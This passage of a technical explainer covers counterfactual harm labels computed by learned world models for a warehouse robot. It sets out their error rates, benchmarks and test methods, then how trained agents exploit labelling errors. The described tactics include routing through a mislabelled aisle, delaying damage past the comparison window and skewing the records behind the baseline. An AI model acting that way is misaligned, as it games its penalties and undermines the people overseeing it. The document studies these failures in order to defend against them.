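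Now suppose a more careful robot causes only 10 breakages, while the forklift still accounts for 200. The same simulator correctly labels 9 of the 10 and wrongly labels 20 of the 200, so only 9 of its 29 true labels are right, or 31%. In general, if the robot caused c breakages and n crates would have broken anyway, the share of true labels that are correct is

c(1 − m) / (c(1 − m) + n·f)

where f is the rate of false blames and m the rate of missed harms. With both rates at 10% and n = 200, most of the true labels are wrong once the robot causes fewer than 23 breakages. Training an agent to avoid harm therefore makes its labels less reliable, even if the simulator stays the same.

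An engineer who knows the error rates can correct the total. The careful robot's runs have 210 broken crates and 29 true labels, and both error rates are 10%, so the number of breaks it caused is (29 − 0.1 × 210) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 10. But if she believed both error rates were 12%, she would get 5. The correction also doesn't show which of the 29 labels are wrong.

### What the two errors do to an agent

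A robot that stands still all night follows the baseline exactly, so it should never get the label. With this simulator, it gets the label in 20 of 1,000 runs, because the real forklift breaks 200 crates and the simulated one leaves 20 of those intact. A robot that takes the aisle gets 110 labels. The 20 false labels occur in both cases, so they don't affect the robot's choice between the two. But the robot could avoid them by blocking the forklift, and a starting-state baseline encourages the same interference.

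If the simulator's errors depend on where the robot is, false labels can also keep the robot away from harmless work. A learned model may be less accurate when it has to predict what would happen to a shelf without a robot that is nearby. Suppose it makes its 10% error only for runs through the aisle, and the robot passes without disturbing anything. The robot then gets 20 false labels for taking the aisle and none for standing still, although the same 200 crates break either way.

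Missed harms weaken the penalty. If the simulator misses one harm in ten at random, the average penalty shrinks by a tenth, and the designer can compensate by increasing the penalty's weight. Misses concentrated in one place are worse. If the simulator always predicts that crates on the top shelf will fall, the robot can knock them down without penalty, and training may lead it to do so.

False blames and missed harms can cancel out in the total. If the robot caused 100 breakages, a simulator that produced 20 of each error would still attribute 100 to it, but 40 labels would be wrong.

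### How errors grow along a rollout

A rollout feeds each prediction back into the model, so an early error affects everything after it. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) states two conditions that limit the damage. A prediction that starts from the correct state is off by at most ε, and two starting states a distance d apart lead to predictions at most L·d apart. If d_h is the error after h steps, then

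d_{h+1} ≤ L·d_h + ε

and, since the rollout starts from the correct state,

d_h ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^{h−1}) = ε(L^h − 1) / (L − 1)

for any L other than 1. If L = 1, the bound is hε. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, gives the same rate of growth and traces it to an analysis from 2018.

Suppose each one-step prediction of the crate's position is off by at most 1 mm. With L = 1.2, the bound on the accumulated error is about 4 cm after 12 steps and 1.2 m after 30. With L = 1, it is 12 mm and 30 mm at those same steps, and with L = 0.9 it never exceeds 10 mm. L is large for a crate balanced on the edge of a shelf, where a tiny difference decides whether it falls, and it is below 1 for an object that is coming to rest.

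Most of these errors don't change an event label. In the earlier example, the crate would have slid 5 cm under the baseline and the edge was 8 cm away, so an error of less than 3 cm leaves the label correct. With L = 1.2, the bound passes 3 cm at step 11, and from then on the label could be wrong.

The formula gives a worst case, and *Beyond a single latent space* describes the formula's constants as conditions on particular rollouts, not measured properties of the paper's models. Measured errors differ a lot between models. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models in simple simulated environments and found that MoSim's error started low and then grew exponentially, while the other three models deteriorated less. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell over time, probably because the object stopped moving.

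*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) fed recorded robot actions into three world models for 100 steps. The predicted images were about equally good early on, but by step 100 one model's were badly corrupted in all three examples of a long manipulation task. To limit such errors, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) normalises the values inside the network at each step, which gives an error bound that grows in proportion to rollout length instead of exponentially.

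### Real against simulated, and simulated against simulated

A label compares a real course of events with a simulated one, so any error in the simulation affects the comparison. Suppose crates break in 30% of real runs with the robot and 20% without it, but the simulated shelf is too steady, so the simulated rates are 25% and 15%. Comparing the real runs with the simulated baseline gives an effect of 30 − 15 = 15 percentage points, although the true effect is 10. The same comparison attributes breakages in 20 − 15 = 5% of runs to a robot that stands still.

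Comparing two simulated courses gives the correct answer, 25 − 15 = 10, because both contain the same error and it cancels. Only shared errors cancel, so a mistake about how hard the robot bumps the shelf would remain, since it affects only the course with the robot.

Two simulated runs are also not enough to label a particular real run. If the crate really broke but stays whole in the simulated run with the robot, there is no simulated break to compare with the baseline. *Counterfactual World Models* adds the predicted difference between two actions to the observed outcome, which keeps the real outcome and still cancels the error shared by the two predictions. The rule's accuracy doesn't depend on one particular image encoder, since it was 81–95% with four others on the same simulators.

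### A driving benchmark with known answers

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, tested how well world models answer "what if" in the driving simulator CARLA, which can run the same scene again with a different action. Each of their 186 cases has three runs:

1. In the recorded run, the camera car drives as it did and something happens. For example, another car comes out of a side street.
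2. In the second run, the camera car speeds up, slows down or stops, and everything else repeats exactly. This is the true answer.
3. In the third run, the camera car does the same as in the second, but the event never happens.

All three runs share the first 1.5 seconds. A world model normally receives this shared history and the new action, and produces a video of the next second. The score, called the recovered fraction, is 1 if the video matches the true answer, 0 if it matches the run without the event, and 0.5 if it is equally similar to both.

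Zhang and colleagues tested two published models, Vista and DrivingWorld, first in this normal way and then with the recorded outcome as an extra input. For the second method, a program estimates the distance to everything in the recorded video and redraws the scene from where the camera would have been. The world model fills in the parts the recording doesn't show, without any retraining.

| Event | Vista, history and action only | Vista, with recorded outcome | DrivingWorld, history and action only | DrivingWorld, with recorded outcome |
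|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emerges from a side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Car ahead cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Car ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

These scores use the DINOv2 encoder to compare images. With CLIP instead, the overall scores rose from 0.33 to 0.65 for Vista and from 0.24 to 0.64 for DrivingWorld. The side-street cases are the clearest test, because the recorded car only appears after the shared history ends. In the example the paper shows, neither model generated that car. The braking cases are the least informative, since speeding up makes the car ahead look larger whether or not that car brakes.

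The improvement comes mostly from the recorded outcome. Redrawing the recording, with the original prediction left in the gaps, gave a recovered fraction of 0.68 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld. Taking the redrawn frames from half a second earlier in the same recording lowered the scores to 0.40 and 0.41. Frames from a similar event in another case still scored 0.62 and 0.64, but the pictures were much further from the true answer on a separate measure of visual difference. The recovered fraction can therefore be high when the pictures show the right kind of event but the wrong instance of it.

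When the baseline omits an event, the labels wrongly attribute that event's effects to the robot. Suppose a forklift appears at step 6 and a simulator that starts from step 0 never includes it. The labels would then attribute every broken crate to the robot, and only 100 of the 300 "true" labels would be correct. The benchmark doesn't measure how often this happens, because the recovered fraction measures how similar the images are, not whether the labels are correct.

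The models had also not trained on images from CARLA, so they might score higher on real footage. The other vehicles followed fixed scripts, so carrying them over from the recording was always correct. On a real road, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a pedestrian might have stopped if the car had slowed down, but the redrawn pedestrian would keep walking.

### Robot models that predict success

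Robot world models learn mostly from successful demonstrations, so they may show a robot succeeding even when its action should fail. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this optimism bias. The benchmark keeps the starting scene the same and changes successful actions in six ways that should cause failure: too weak a grip, releasing too early, slipping while carrying, shaking on contact, tilting the wrist, and overshooting the object. Its failure-preservation score is the percentage of cases in which the predicted video still shows the failure.

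Nine of the twelve model versions tested scored below 50. The six that receive motor commands scored between 12.8 and 48.7. The other six receive a written description of the action, and one of them, WAN 2.1, had the best score overall, 87.2. The two groups are hard to compare because a description of a failed grasp may make the failure more obvious than a slightly weaker motor command does.

Extra training on one robot's data made a model called DreamDojo much better at showing ordinary actions. The share of tasks its smaller version completed in the videos rose from 14% to 92%, but its failure preservation score fell from 48.7 to 23.1. The fall may be partly because the model rarely showed success before the extra training, so it had fewer chances to show it wrongly. The larger version did worse on failure preservation, scoring 12.8 both before and after the extra training.

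These scores are approximate. Language models that can read images judged the videos and agreed with human experts on just over 85% of test samples. Most of the percentages match a whole number of cases out of 39, which suggests about 39 failure cases per model, so differences of a few points mean little. All the tasks were short and took place on a tabletop.

Optimism bias can cause false blame or missed harm. When a real breakage is compared with a simulated baseline in which the robot handles the crate cautiously, the model may show the cautious attempt succeeding when it would also have failed, so the robot is wrongly blamed. When both the actual course and the baseline are simulated, the model may leave the breakage out of the actual course, so the harm is missed.

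### Training models on the effects of actions

A model trained only to reproduce recorded videos can do well while almost ignoring the robot's actions, because the scene alone often shows what will happen next. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) addresses this with Action Effect Matching. The researchers added random noise to a robot's movements as it played with objects, and recorded the noise. During training, they compare how the outcome varies with the noise in the recorded videos and in the model's generated videos.

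For example, suppose the noise makes a push slightly harder or softer than planned, and each extra unit of force moves the crate β centimetres further in reality and β̂ centimetres further in the model. The training penalty is proportional to (β − β̂)², so it is zero only if the model responds in the right direction and by the right amount. A model that moved the crate left whenever the real crate moved right would get a large penalty, even though it could still match the real videos on average because pushes go both ways.

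The researchers then ran robot control policies both on real robots and inside the world models, and measured the correlation between the two sets of success rates. It rose from 0.47 to 0.79 with DreamDojo on a single-arm robot, and from 0.30 to 0.69 with Cosmos3 on a two-armed robot. As a check, they also trained a model with the noise records shuffled between episodes, so that the noise no longer matched the outcome. Its videos were worse than those from ordinary training.

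The correlations are imprecise because they come from a small number of policy versions and two tasks per robot. They also don't measure whether the predicted success rates are right. A model that predicted every policy's success rate 20 points too high would still have a correlation of 1, but it would give false blames when the baseline would really have failed. The method matches average effects, so no amount of recorded data would let it establish which real outcome belongs with which baseline outcome.

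Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, address a related failure they call counterfactual collapse, in which a model predicts nearly the same future for two actions with different consequences, usually because the early images look alike. For instance, pushing an object hidden behind a screen may change nothing visible but still determine whether the robot can reach it later. During training, their method pushes apart the model's internal predictions for actions with different outcomes and pulls together those for actions with the same outcome.

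They also measure separability, the probability that two actions with different outcomes are further apart in the model's predictions than two actions with the same outcome. Random guessing would score 0.5. On a task of pushing partly hidden objects, the best of five ordinary models scored 0.71 and theirs scored 0.84. The success rate of planning with the model rose from 65% to 75%. Across the five ordinary models, separability and planning success had a correlation of at least 0.94, though five models is a small sample.

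Computing separability requires the true outcomes of the actions, which came from the simulator here. Separability also doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct. A model that swapped the outcomes of two actions, so that the crate fell when the robot stood still and stayed up when the robot hit the shelf, would have the same separability, but every label from it would be wrong.

### Replaying the recorded actions

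The easiest way to test a simulator is to start it from a recorded state, feed in the actions the agent took, and compare the result with the trace. The engineer should let the simulator run on its own predictions for as long as the labels require. If she resets it to the recorded state after every step, it can pass despite small errors that would add up over a full rollout. When outcomes depend on chance, a single mismatch proves little, so she should compare rates. In the warehouse, about 30% of the simulated runs through the aisle should end with a broken crate.

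This test doesn't check the simulator's predictions for actions the agent didn't take. Simulators of the northern and southern warehouses would both pass, even though they produce opposite labels. A model that ignores the robot's actions can also pass if the robot always does the same thing in the same situation.

### Checking that nothing else changes

Changing the robot's action in one aisle shouldn't change the lighting in another. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls the general principle the same-world constraint.

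*Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) turns this into a test for video models. The model generates a video, and the program stores the random numbers it used. The model then generates a second video with the same beginning and the same random numbers, but with different actions from some step onwards. Sharing the random numbers prevents the videos from differing by chance almost everywhere, so any difference in a part of the scene that the new actions couldn't have affected is an error.

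The program finds the parts the action could affect by running the environment's own simulator twice from the same state, once with each set of actions, and marking where the results differ. The total difference outside the marked area is the locality violation. Ma and colleagues also propose using the score as a training signal.

A model that ignores actions gets a perfect locality score, since its two videos are identical. Ma and colleagues therefore add a second measure, which compares the marked area with the simulator's true result. Locality alone also misses any mistake inside the marked area, such as a crate that falls when it should only wobble. When the camera moves with the agent, nearly every pixel changes and the test is undefined. So far there is only a small grid-world illustration.

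The locality test also uses pairs of simulated courses. It works because the program generated the first video and so has the random numbers behind it. For a real trace, the model has to infer the disturbance, and it could do so badly even if it passes the test.

### Comparing with forked runs

A resettable simulator such as CARLA can provide the correct label for each run. An engineer saves the simulator's state at the start, runs it once with the robot's actions and once with the baseline under the same hidden disturbance, and computes the label from the two runs. She then computes a second label using the world model, giving it only the trace, which is all it would have in practice. Comparing the two labels directly measures false blames and missed harms.

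Measuring the error rates can take many runs, because each rate applies to only some of the runs. To measure a 10% false-blame rate to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, she needs about 384 crates that would have broken anyway. At 200 per 1,000 runs, that takes about 1,900 runs. To measure the miss rate to the same precision, she needs 384 crates that the robot did break, which takes about 3,800 runs. If the robot causes only 10 breakages per 1,000 runs, she needs more than 38,000 runs.

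The test can't detect errors that the world model shares with the resettable simulator, or errors that come from differences between that simulator and the real warehouse. If the forklift in the resettable simulator never reacts to the robot and the world model makes the same mistake, the test won't detect it. The simulator's programmers also chose its coupling, so agreement with the simulator doesn't show that the coupling is physically right.

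### Doing nothing at random times

The remaining test uses the real system. At the start of a randomly chosen 10% of runs, the engineer orders the robot to stand still, then compares the share of crates that break in those runs with the simulator's baseline prediction. Because the choice is random, the idle runs have, on average, the same mixture of busy and quiet nights as the others.

Ordinary logs don't have this property. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023), about simulators built to copy a particular real system, shows that logs can't be used to certify such a simulator as causally accurate without strong assumptions, for example that nothing unrecorded influenced the choice of action. Logs can still be used to prove a simulator wrong. Suppose the robot stood still in 60% of recorded runs, and crates broke in 10% of those. If the robot had always stood still, the breakage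 rate would be at least 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%, if no crates broke in the other 40% of runs, and at most 6% + 40% = 46%, if crates broke in all of them. A simulator that predicts 50% is therefore wrong, but the logs don't rule out predictions of 20% or 40%. The paper extends this classical calculation to processes with many steps.

Random idling removes most of that uncertainty. If the true rate is 20% and the simulator predicts 25%, about 500 idle runs give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If one run in ten is idle, this takes about 5,000 runs in total.

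The idle runs also provide a check on the labels. In these runs the robot did what the baseline prescribes, so any breakage attributed to it is mislabelled. This check is useful for a simulator that rolls the baseline out from the start. A method that adds a predicted difference to the observed outcome always passes, because the difference between an action and itself is zero.

Random idling can't show whether the simulator gets individual runs right when the robot was active, because the average can be correct while false blames and missed harms cancel out. The test also covers only the baseline that the robot actually carries out, so an engineer who labels events against a braking baseline has to test braking. Idling at random moments would also be dangerous in a moving car.

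### Finding the step that went wrong

When a test fails, the simulator may contain hundreds of errors, most of which have no effect on the result. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, Li, Lee and colleagues look for the errors that affect it. They start with a policy that does well in a world model and worse in the real environment, and ask at which steps the difference between the two caused the drop in performance.

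The method builds mixed runs that follow what really happened at some steps and the world model at the others. A step matters if switching it to the model's version restores the lost score. Because the effects of steps can combine, the method uses the Shapley value to divide the lost score among them.

A run of 1,750 steps has far too many combinations to try, so the method splits the run in half, measures each half's contribution, discards any half that contributes almost nothing, and splits what remains. After 11 rounds, it has narrowed the search to single steps.

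In one experiment, an agent scored 21 in the normal version of the video game Pong and 15 in a version where the screen went black at 15 randomly chosen steps. Only two of these blackouts, at steps 536 and 1,311, caused the lower score. The first made the agent lose a point around step 600, so looking at what happened just before the score dropped would have missed it. For a run of 3,000 steps, the method found both blackouts with 156 simulated runs, while the same calculation without the repeated halving failed with 5,000. In a simple grid world, the method found up to five planted errors in runs of a million steps.

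The method assumes that the harmful errors are few and push the result in the same direction. If one error makes the simulated crate slide too far and another, a few steps later, makes it slide too little, the method may discard the half that contains both because it seems harmless. Li and colleagues tested the method only on errors they had planted. They used an unchanged game as the world model and an altered one as reality, so the results don't show how well the method handles the many small errors of a learned model.

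The same search could explain a wrong label if the engineer replaced the score with the label. Suppose the forklift broke the crate at step 12 of an idle run, but the simulator predicted that the crate would survive. She can insert the recorded events into the first half of the simulated run, then the second, and keep narrowing the range to find which events make the crate fall. She might find that the error is at step 6, where the simulated forklift passes without shaking the shelf. It would then help to collect more recordings of passing forklifts rather than of the robot.

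This works for idle runs because the real baseline was recorded. When the robot took the aisle, the baseline never happened, so there are no real events to insert. The engineer can instead look for errors in the simulation of what the robot did, or use a resettable simulator to run both the robot's action and the baseline.

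## How agents exploit the simulator's errors

An error in the simulator does more damage once an agent trains on the simulator's labels, because training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward, including behaviour that does so only because the labels are wrong. If a labelling error gives one route fewer penalties, the learning algorithm makes the agent take that route more often, even if the agent doesn't know that the simulator exists.

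### How one bad aisle pays

Suppose a trip through the short aisle earns 1 more reward than the long way round, where nothing breaks, and each caused_breakage label subtracts 20 from the reward. Under the coupling with the greatest overlap, the robot causes a breakage in 10% of its trips through the aisle. With correct labels, a trip through the aisle earns an average of 1 − 20 × 0.10 = −1 relative to the long way, so a trained robot takes the long way.

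Now suppose the warehouse has 50 short aisles like this one, and the simulator exaggerates the forklift's vibration in aisle 37. It predicts that 90% of the crates that break there would have broken anyway, when the true share is two thirds. Crates still break in 30% of trips, but only a tenth of those breakages get a label, so 3% of trips are labeled and the aisle appears to be worth 1 − 20 × 0.03 = +0.4. A trained robot goes through aisle 37 on every trip and causes a breakage in 10% of them, as it would in any other aisle.

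Testing the simulator before training would probably not reveal the problem. If the engineer tests 100 trips in each aisle, the simulator mislabels about 7 of the 5,000, so 99.86% of its labels are right. It misses 7 of the 500 breakages that the robot caused, or 1.4%. After training, the robot makes every trip through aisle 37, and the simulator misses 70% of the breakages it causes. The simulator hasn't changed, but the 1.4% was an average over all the aisles, and the robot now uses only one.

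Using aisle 37 benefits the robot whenever the simulator misses more than half of the harm there, because the robot breaks even at a label rate of 5%. Raising the penalty per label from 20 to 40 would make the aisle worth −0.2, so the robot would avoid it. But this would also double the penalty each time the robot is wrongly blamed, and no penalty is high enough to deter the robot from an aisle where the simulator misses all the harm.

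An agent can also exploit small errors spread across the simulator. Suppose the label rate in each aisle is off by a random amount that averages zero, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Among 50 aisles, the lowest rate will typically be about 5.5%, which makes that aisle worth −0.1. Among 1,000 possible routes, it will be about 3.5%, which makes that route worth +0.3. An agent that can try more options is therefore more likely to find an error it can exploit.

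According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a paper on training with imperfect rewards, maximising a proxy reward can lead to reward hacking if the proxy scores a bad outcome above the best one. In the warehouse, the bad outcome is the trip through aisle 37, which scores +0.4, and the best is the long way round, which scores 0. The paper also describes a milder kind of damage. If the simulator missed only 40% of the harm in aisle 37, the aisle would score −0.2, below the long way but well above the other aisles. A robot that starts by choosing mostly among short aisles could then move towards aisle 37 and keep using it for a while before learning to take the long way.

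### Other ways to lose a label

An agent can also reach states where the baseline is wrong by entering unfamiliar situations. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey mostly about language models, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that strong optimisation pushes an agent towards situations that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the evaluator's scores are least reliable. For a robot, these could be an unusual stack of crates or a shelf approached from behind.

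Even if the simulator makes no errors, an agent can avoid a label by delaying the harm until after the comparison ends. Suppose the comparison ends at step 25, when the lorry collects the crates. A robot that knocks a crate down at step 12 gets a label, but one that cracks the crate so that it falls apart at step 31 does not, because the crate is still in one piece at step 25 in both courses of events. Training then favours slow damage over fast damage, even if both save the same amount of time.

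Under a stepwise baseline, an early action can make later harm the default, as with the car that accelerates towards a red light. A robot could also switch on a conveyor belt with no barrier at its end and get at most one label, however many crates fell off. Naiff and Goel describe a similar gap in penalties that depend on the agent's own abilities. If the agent creates a second agent, these penalties can overlook what the second agent does.

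The agent can also change the baseline if the simulator learns from the agent's experience. Suppose the simulator learns what happens under inaction from the nights when the robot chose to stand still. On busy nights the forklift breaks 40% of the crates, and on quiet nights it breaks none. If the robot stands still only on busy nights, and the simulator has no record of how busy each night was, it learns that 40% of crates break without the robot. That exceeds the 30% that break behind the robot, so under the coupling with the greatest overlap, every breakage counts as one that would have happened anyway, and the labels disappear. A default policy learned from the agent's recent behavior has the same weakness, because it gradually becomes careless if the agent is careless.

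*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Driving through aisle 37 is gaming. Skewing the records behind the baseline is closer to tampering, since the paper lists the feedback that trains a reward model, along with the model's observations and code, among the things an agent might interfere with. A better reward model can in principle remove the opportunities for gaming, but it is not enough to prevent tampering, which bypasses or changes the model.

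### Why an imperfect model is almost always exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies agents that train or plan inside a world model. It asks whether the model could be wrong and still rank every policy as reality does. Let J(π) be the average total reward of policy π, with later rewards discounted. Two transition models T and T′, one of which may be the real environment, are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

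J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

In other words, one policy scores higher in the real environment and the other scores higher in the world model. The definition depends on how the policies rank, not on the size of the prediction errors, so a model that predicts every reward 10% too high is harmless by this standard.

The main theorem says that exploitation is unavoidable for any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all policies whose action probabilities differ from it slightly. There are two exceptions, namely models that rank all policies identically and models under which every policy has the same value. The proof compares the directions in which a small change of policy improves J_T and J_T′:

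1. If the two directions differ at some policy in the open set, some small change improves the value under one model and lowers it under the other. The policies just before and after this change form an exploiting pair.
2. Otherwise the directions agree throughout the open set. In a finite environment, J is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and such functions are so rigid that agreement in a small region forces agreement everywhere. The two models then rank all policies identically, which is one of the exceptions.

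Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always choose the same action in each state, doesn't help, because these sets also contain open sets. Restricting it to a finite list of policies may help, but the paper doesn't guarantee that a useful and safe imperfect model exists for every such list.

The theorem doesn't show that every imperfect model is dangerous. The two policies may differ by a negligible amount, and training may never produce either of them. The paper therefore defines ε-exploitability, which requires the real environment and the model to disagree by more than ε in both directions. It then derives a safe horizon, the longest effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) at which such a disagreement is impossible. For rewards between 0 and 1 it is

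H = ( (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ) / 2

Here δ is the model's largest error in any state and action, measured as the greatest difference between the real and predicted probabilities of any set of next states. The derivation starts from a known limit on how far a policy's value can differ between two models. With h for the effective horizon, the limit is

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

If one policy's value is higher by more than ε under one model, and the other policy's value is higher by more than ε under the other model, the errors in the two policies' values add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so B is greater than ε. H is the horizon at which B equals ε.

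With ε = 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. A model with δ = 0.01 is safe up to 11 steps, and one with δ = 0.0001 up to 101 steps, so reducing δ a hundredfold extends the horizon only about tenfold. Because δ is the maximum error, one badly modeled aisle sets it for the whole warehouse, even if average accuracy is high.

Large penalties shorten the horizon further. The warehouse's rewards run from −20 to 1, a range of 21, so a tolerance of 1 in those units corresponds to ε = 1/21. With δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is less than 3 steps. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee that is too weak to justify a long rollout with a typical learned model, though many models will work well over longer horizons.

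### When the simulator only sets the reward

With counterfactual labels, the agent may act in the real warehouse, where the simulator's errors cannot move crates. The trace is real, and the simulator determines only the penalty. Correct labels and simulated labels therefore give two reward functions for the same environment.

This fits the definition of reward hacking that Joar Skalse, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues published in 2022, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* restates. Two reward functions are hackable in a given environment if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. With correct labels, the long way round is worth 0 and aisle 37 is worth −1. With simulated labels, the long way round is still worth 0 but aisle 37 is worth +0.4, so the two reward functions are hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that any two reward functions are hackable over a policy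 set that contains an open set, with the same two exceptions as for models. The theorem assumes that reward depends only on the current state and action, so it covers a baseline that starts at the beginning of the run only if the state also includes the simulated baseline.

A simulator with the exact probability of every next state is unexploitable under the theory of model exploitation, but its labels may still be wrong because of how the actual and baseline runs are coupled. Suppose the robot wedges loose crates into place and topples sound ones, so it causes every breakage, and breakages occur in 30% of its runs. If each label carries a penalty of 5, the aisle is really worth 1 − 5 × 0.3 = −0.5. Gumbel-max sampling with the exact rates attributes only a third of the breakages to the robot, so the aisle appears to be worth 1 − 5 × 0.1 = +0.5 and the robot learns to take it.

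Exploiting labels is in one respect less dangerous than exploiting a whole simulated world. A label can be true only if a crate really broke, so wrong labels can at most let an agent escape every penalty. At worst, the agent behaves as if it were never penalised for harm. This limit disappears if the designer also rewards the agent for preventing harm. A robot could then earn reward by parking beside a sturdy crate that the simulator wrongly predicts the forklift would break.

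*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward signal is flawed and cases where the learning environment has bugs or missing constraints, and notes that the boundary is fuzzy. The usual remedy is to change the reward in the first kind of case and the environment in the second. If a robot trains in the real warehouse with simulated labels, only the reward needs repair, but if it also trains inside the simulator, the reward and the environment may both need repair.

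### Evidence from trained agents

No published experiment appears to show an agent exploiting the simulated baseline behind a counterfactual label. Vaskov and colleagues trained vehicles against counterfactual harm, but their baseline ran in the same simulator as the vehicles, so there were few errors to exploit. The existing evidence that agents exploit simulator errors comes from agents that trained or planned inside learned models.

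In an early case from 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing, but these didn't work in the real game. Making the model's predictions more random made its errors harder to exploit.

*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear recent example. The task was for a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its soft handle and lift it. The researchers recorded 16.5 hours of unstructured play with the real robot, trained a world model on the recordings to predict camera images, and trained the robot's policy entirely inside that model. In one simulated run, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand pulled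 the box closer without touching it.

To fix this, Amigo and colleagues ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, where the box stayed put, and added those recordings to the training data. They repeated this seven times and collected 4.4 hours of recordings, about a fifth of the final dataset. In the two runs they show, the retrained model no longer moved the box without contact. A policy trained in the final model lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts.

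The study doesn't report how often a policy succeeded on the real robot before the repairs, so we can't tell how much the repairs contributed to this success. An ordinary learning algorithm trained in the same repaired model succeeded once in 10 attempts. The model may also have other exploitable errors that the two corrected runs didn't reveal.

In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a planner for a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a cube and move it to a goal. One of their two world models predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. They ran the planner in the simulated environment, retrained the models on the resulting episodes, and then retrained the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with the other. An arm that does nothing already succeeds in 56% of cases,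 because the cube is often close enough to its goal, so these gains are a larger share of the possible improvement than the percentages suggest. Missed grasps that looked successful became much rarer, but Sommer and Schilling say that retraining doesn't eliminate exploitation and that they can't predict when it will recur.

These results make it likely that agents would exploit simulated baselines too, because the learning algorithm works the same way whether a model's error changes the predicted world or only the penalty. They don't show how often this would happen. To test it, one could train an agent in a resettable simulator on a world model's labels and repeatedly compare those labels with labels from forked runs. If the miss rate rose during training while the world model stayed the same, the agent would be moving towards the model's errors.

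### Defences and their costs

A common defence is to train several models on different samples of the data and treat their disagreement as a warning. Suppose one model predicts that 10% of the crates broken in aisle 37 would have survived without the robot, and another predicts 40%. If the labeller uses the higher figure, the label rate rises to 12% of trips, the aisle is worth −1.4, and the robot avoids it. But in a harmless aisle, where the forklift would have broken all the same crates, one model that wrongly predicts 20% survival raises the label rate to 6% and makes the aisle worth −0.2, so the robot gives up a useful route. *HaWMPO* (2026), a method for training robot policies in world models, uses a related idea to reduce the influence of stretches of simulated video that look heavily hallucinated.

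Several models can also make the same mistake, especially if they share training data or an assumption about coupling. A model's own uncertainty may not reveal the mistake either. Amigo and colleagues found that the spread of repeated predictions was 0.67 times the prediction error for their large model and only 0.28 times for their small one, which they call "confidently wrong".

Disagreement between models can also help decide which rollouts to have judged. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) starts simulated rollouts mostly in states where its models disagree, asks a judge which rollout in each pair looks more realistic, and trains on the answers. The judge has to compare realism rather than success, because a judge who prefers success may choose a rollout in which a robot reaches its goal by passing through a wall. In a 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 such judgements raised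 the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the rollouts started in randomly chosen states.

The judge in these tests was a program that knew the true answer. Without that starting model, the method needed about a million judgements to do as well as 1,000 recorded moves. The method is also a poor fit for counterfactual labels, because people easily notice a crate that jumps through the air, but a simulated forklift that shakes a crate down looks as realistic as one that doesn't.

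The most cautious defence uses the highest probability of blame that any plausible causal model allows, taken from the earlier bounds. This method assigns no blame to a robot that does exactly what the baseline prescribes, but it can heavily penalise any other behaviour. Suppose crates in an aisle break in 6% of trips and also in 6% of runs without the robot. Without assumptions about the coupling, the robot might have caused every breakage, so the aisle is worth 1 − 20 × 0.06 = −0.2 and the robot avoids it, even if it never touches a crate.

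Some worst-case methods give up much less reward. Lally and colleagues used 100,000 recorded runs to choose policies for the worst case. In a slippery-ice game, their policies had a guaranteed average reward of 34.6, compared to 34.7 with exact knowledge of the environment and −4.8 for Gumbel-max policies from the same data. The guarantee assumes the engineer knows which moves are possible. If the simulator leaves out the forklift, the true baseline is outside every range it produces.

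Shorter rollouts give errors less time to accumulate, but they make it easier for the agent to delay harm until after the rollout ends. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 1, δ must be below about 0.17% in every state for the safe horizon to reach step 25, when the lorry arrives. This figure applies to planning inside a model, so it is at best a rough guide for labels. A learned value estimate can replace the steps beyond the rollout, but the agent may then exploit errors in the estimate.

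Retraining on the states that the agent visits worked for the humanoid because the real run showed what the model had got wrong. It would not work in the same way for labels, because the error concerns what happens when the robot isn't in aisle 37, and recording more of its trips there wouldn't show that. The engineer would have to send the robot where its policy leads and then make it stand still, or keep it away and watch the forklift. Collecting this data also means letting an exploiting agent operate for a while, with the damage it causes. Wang and colleagues warn that when an agent and its evaluator repeatedly adapt to each other, they may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

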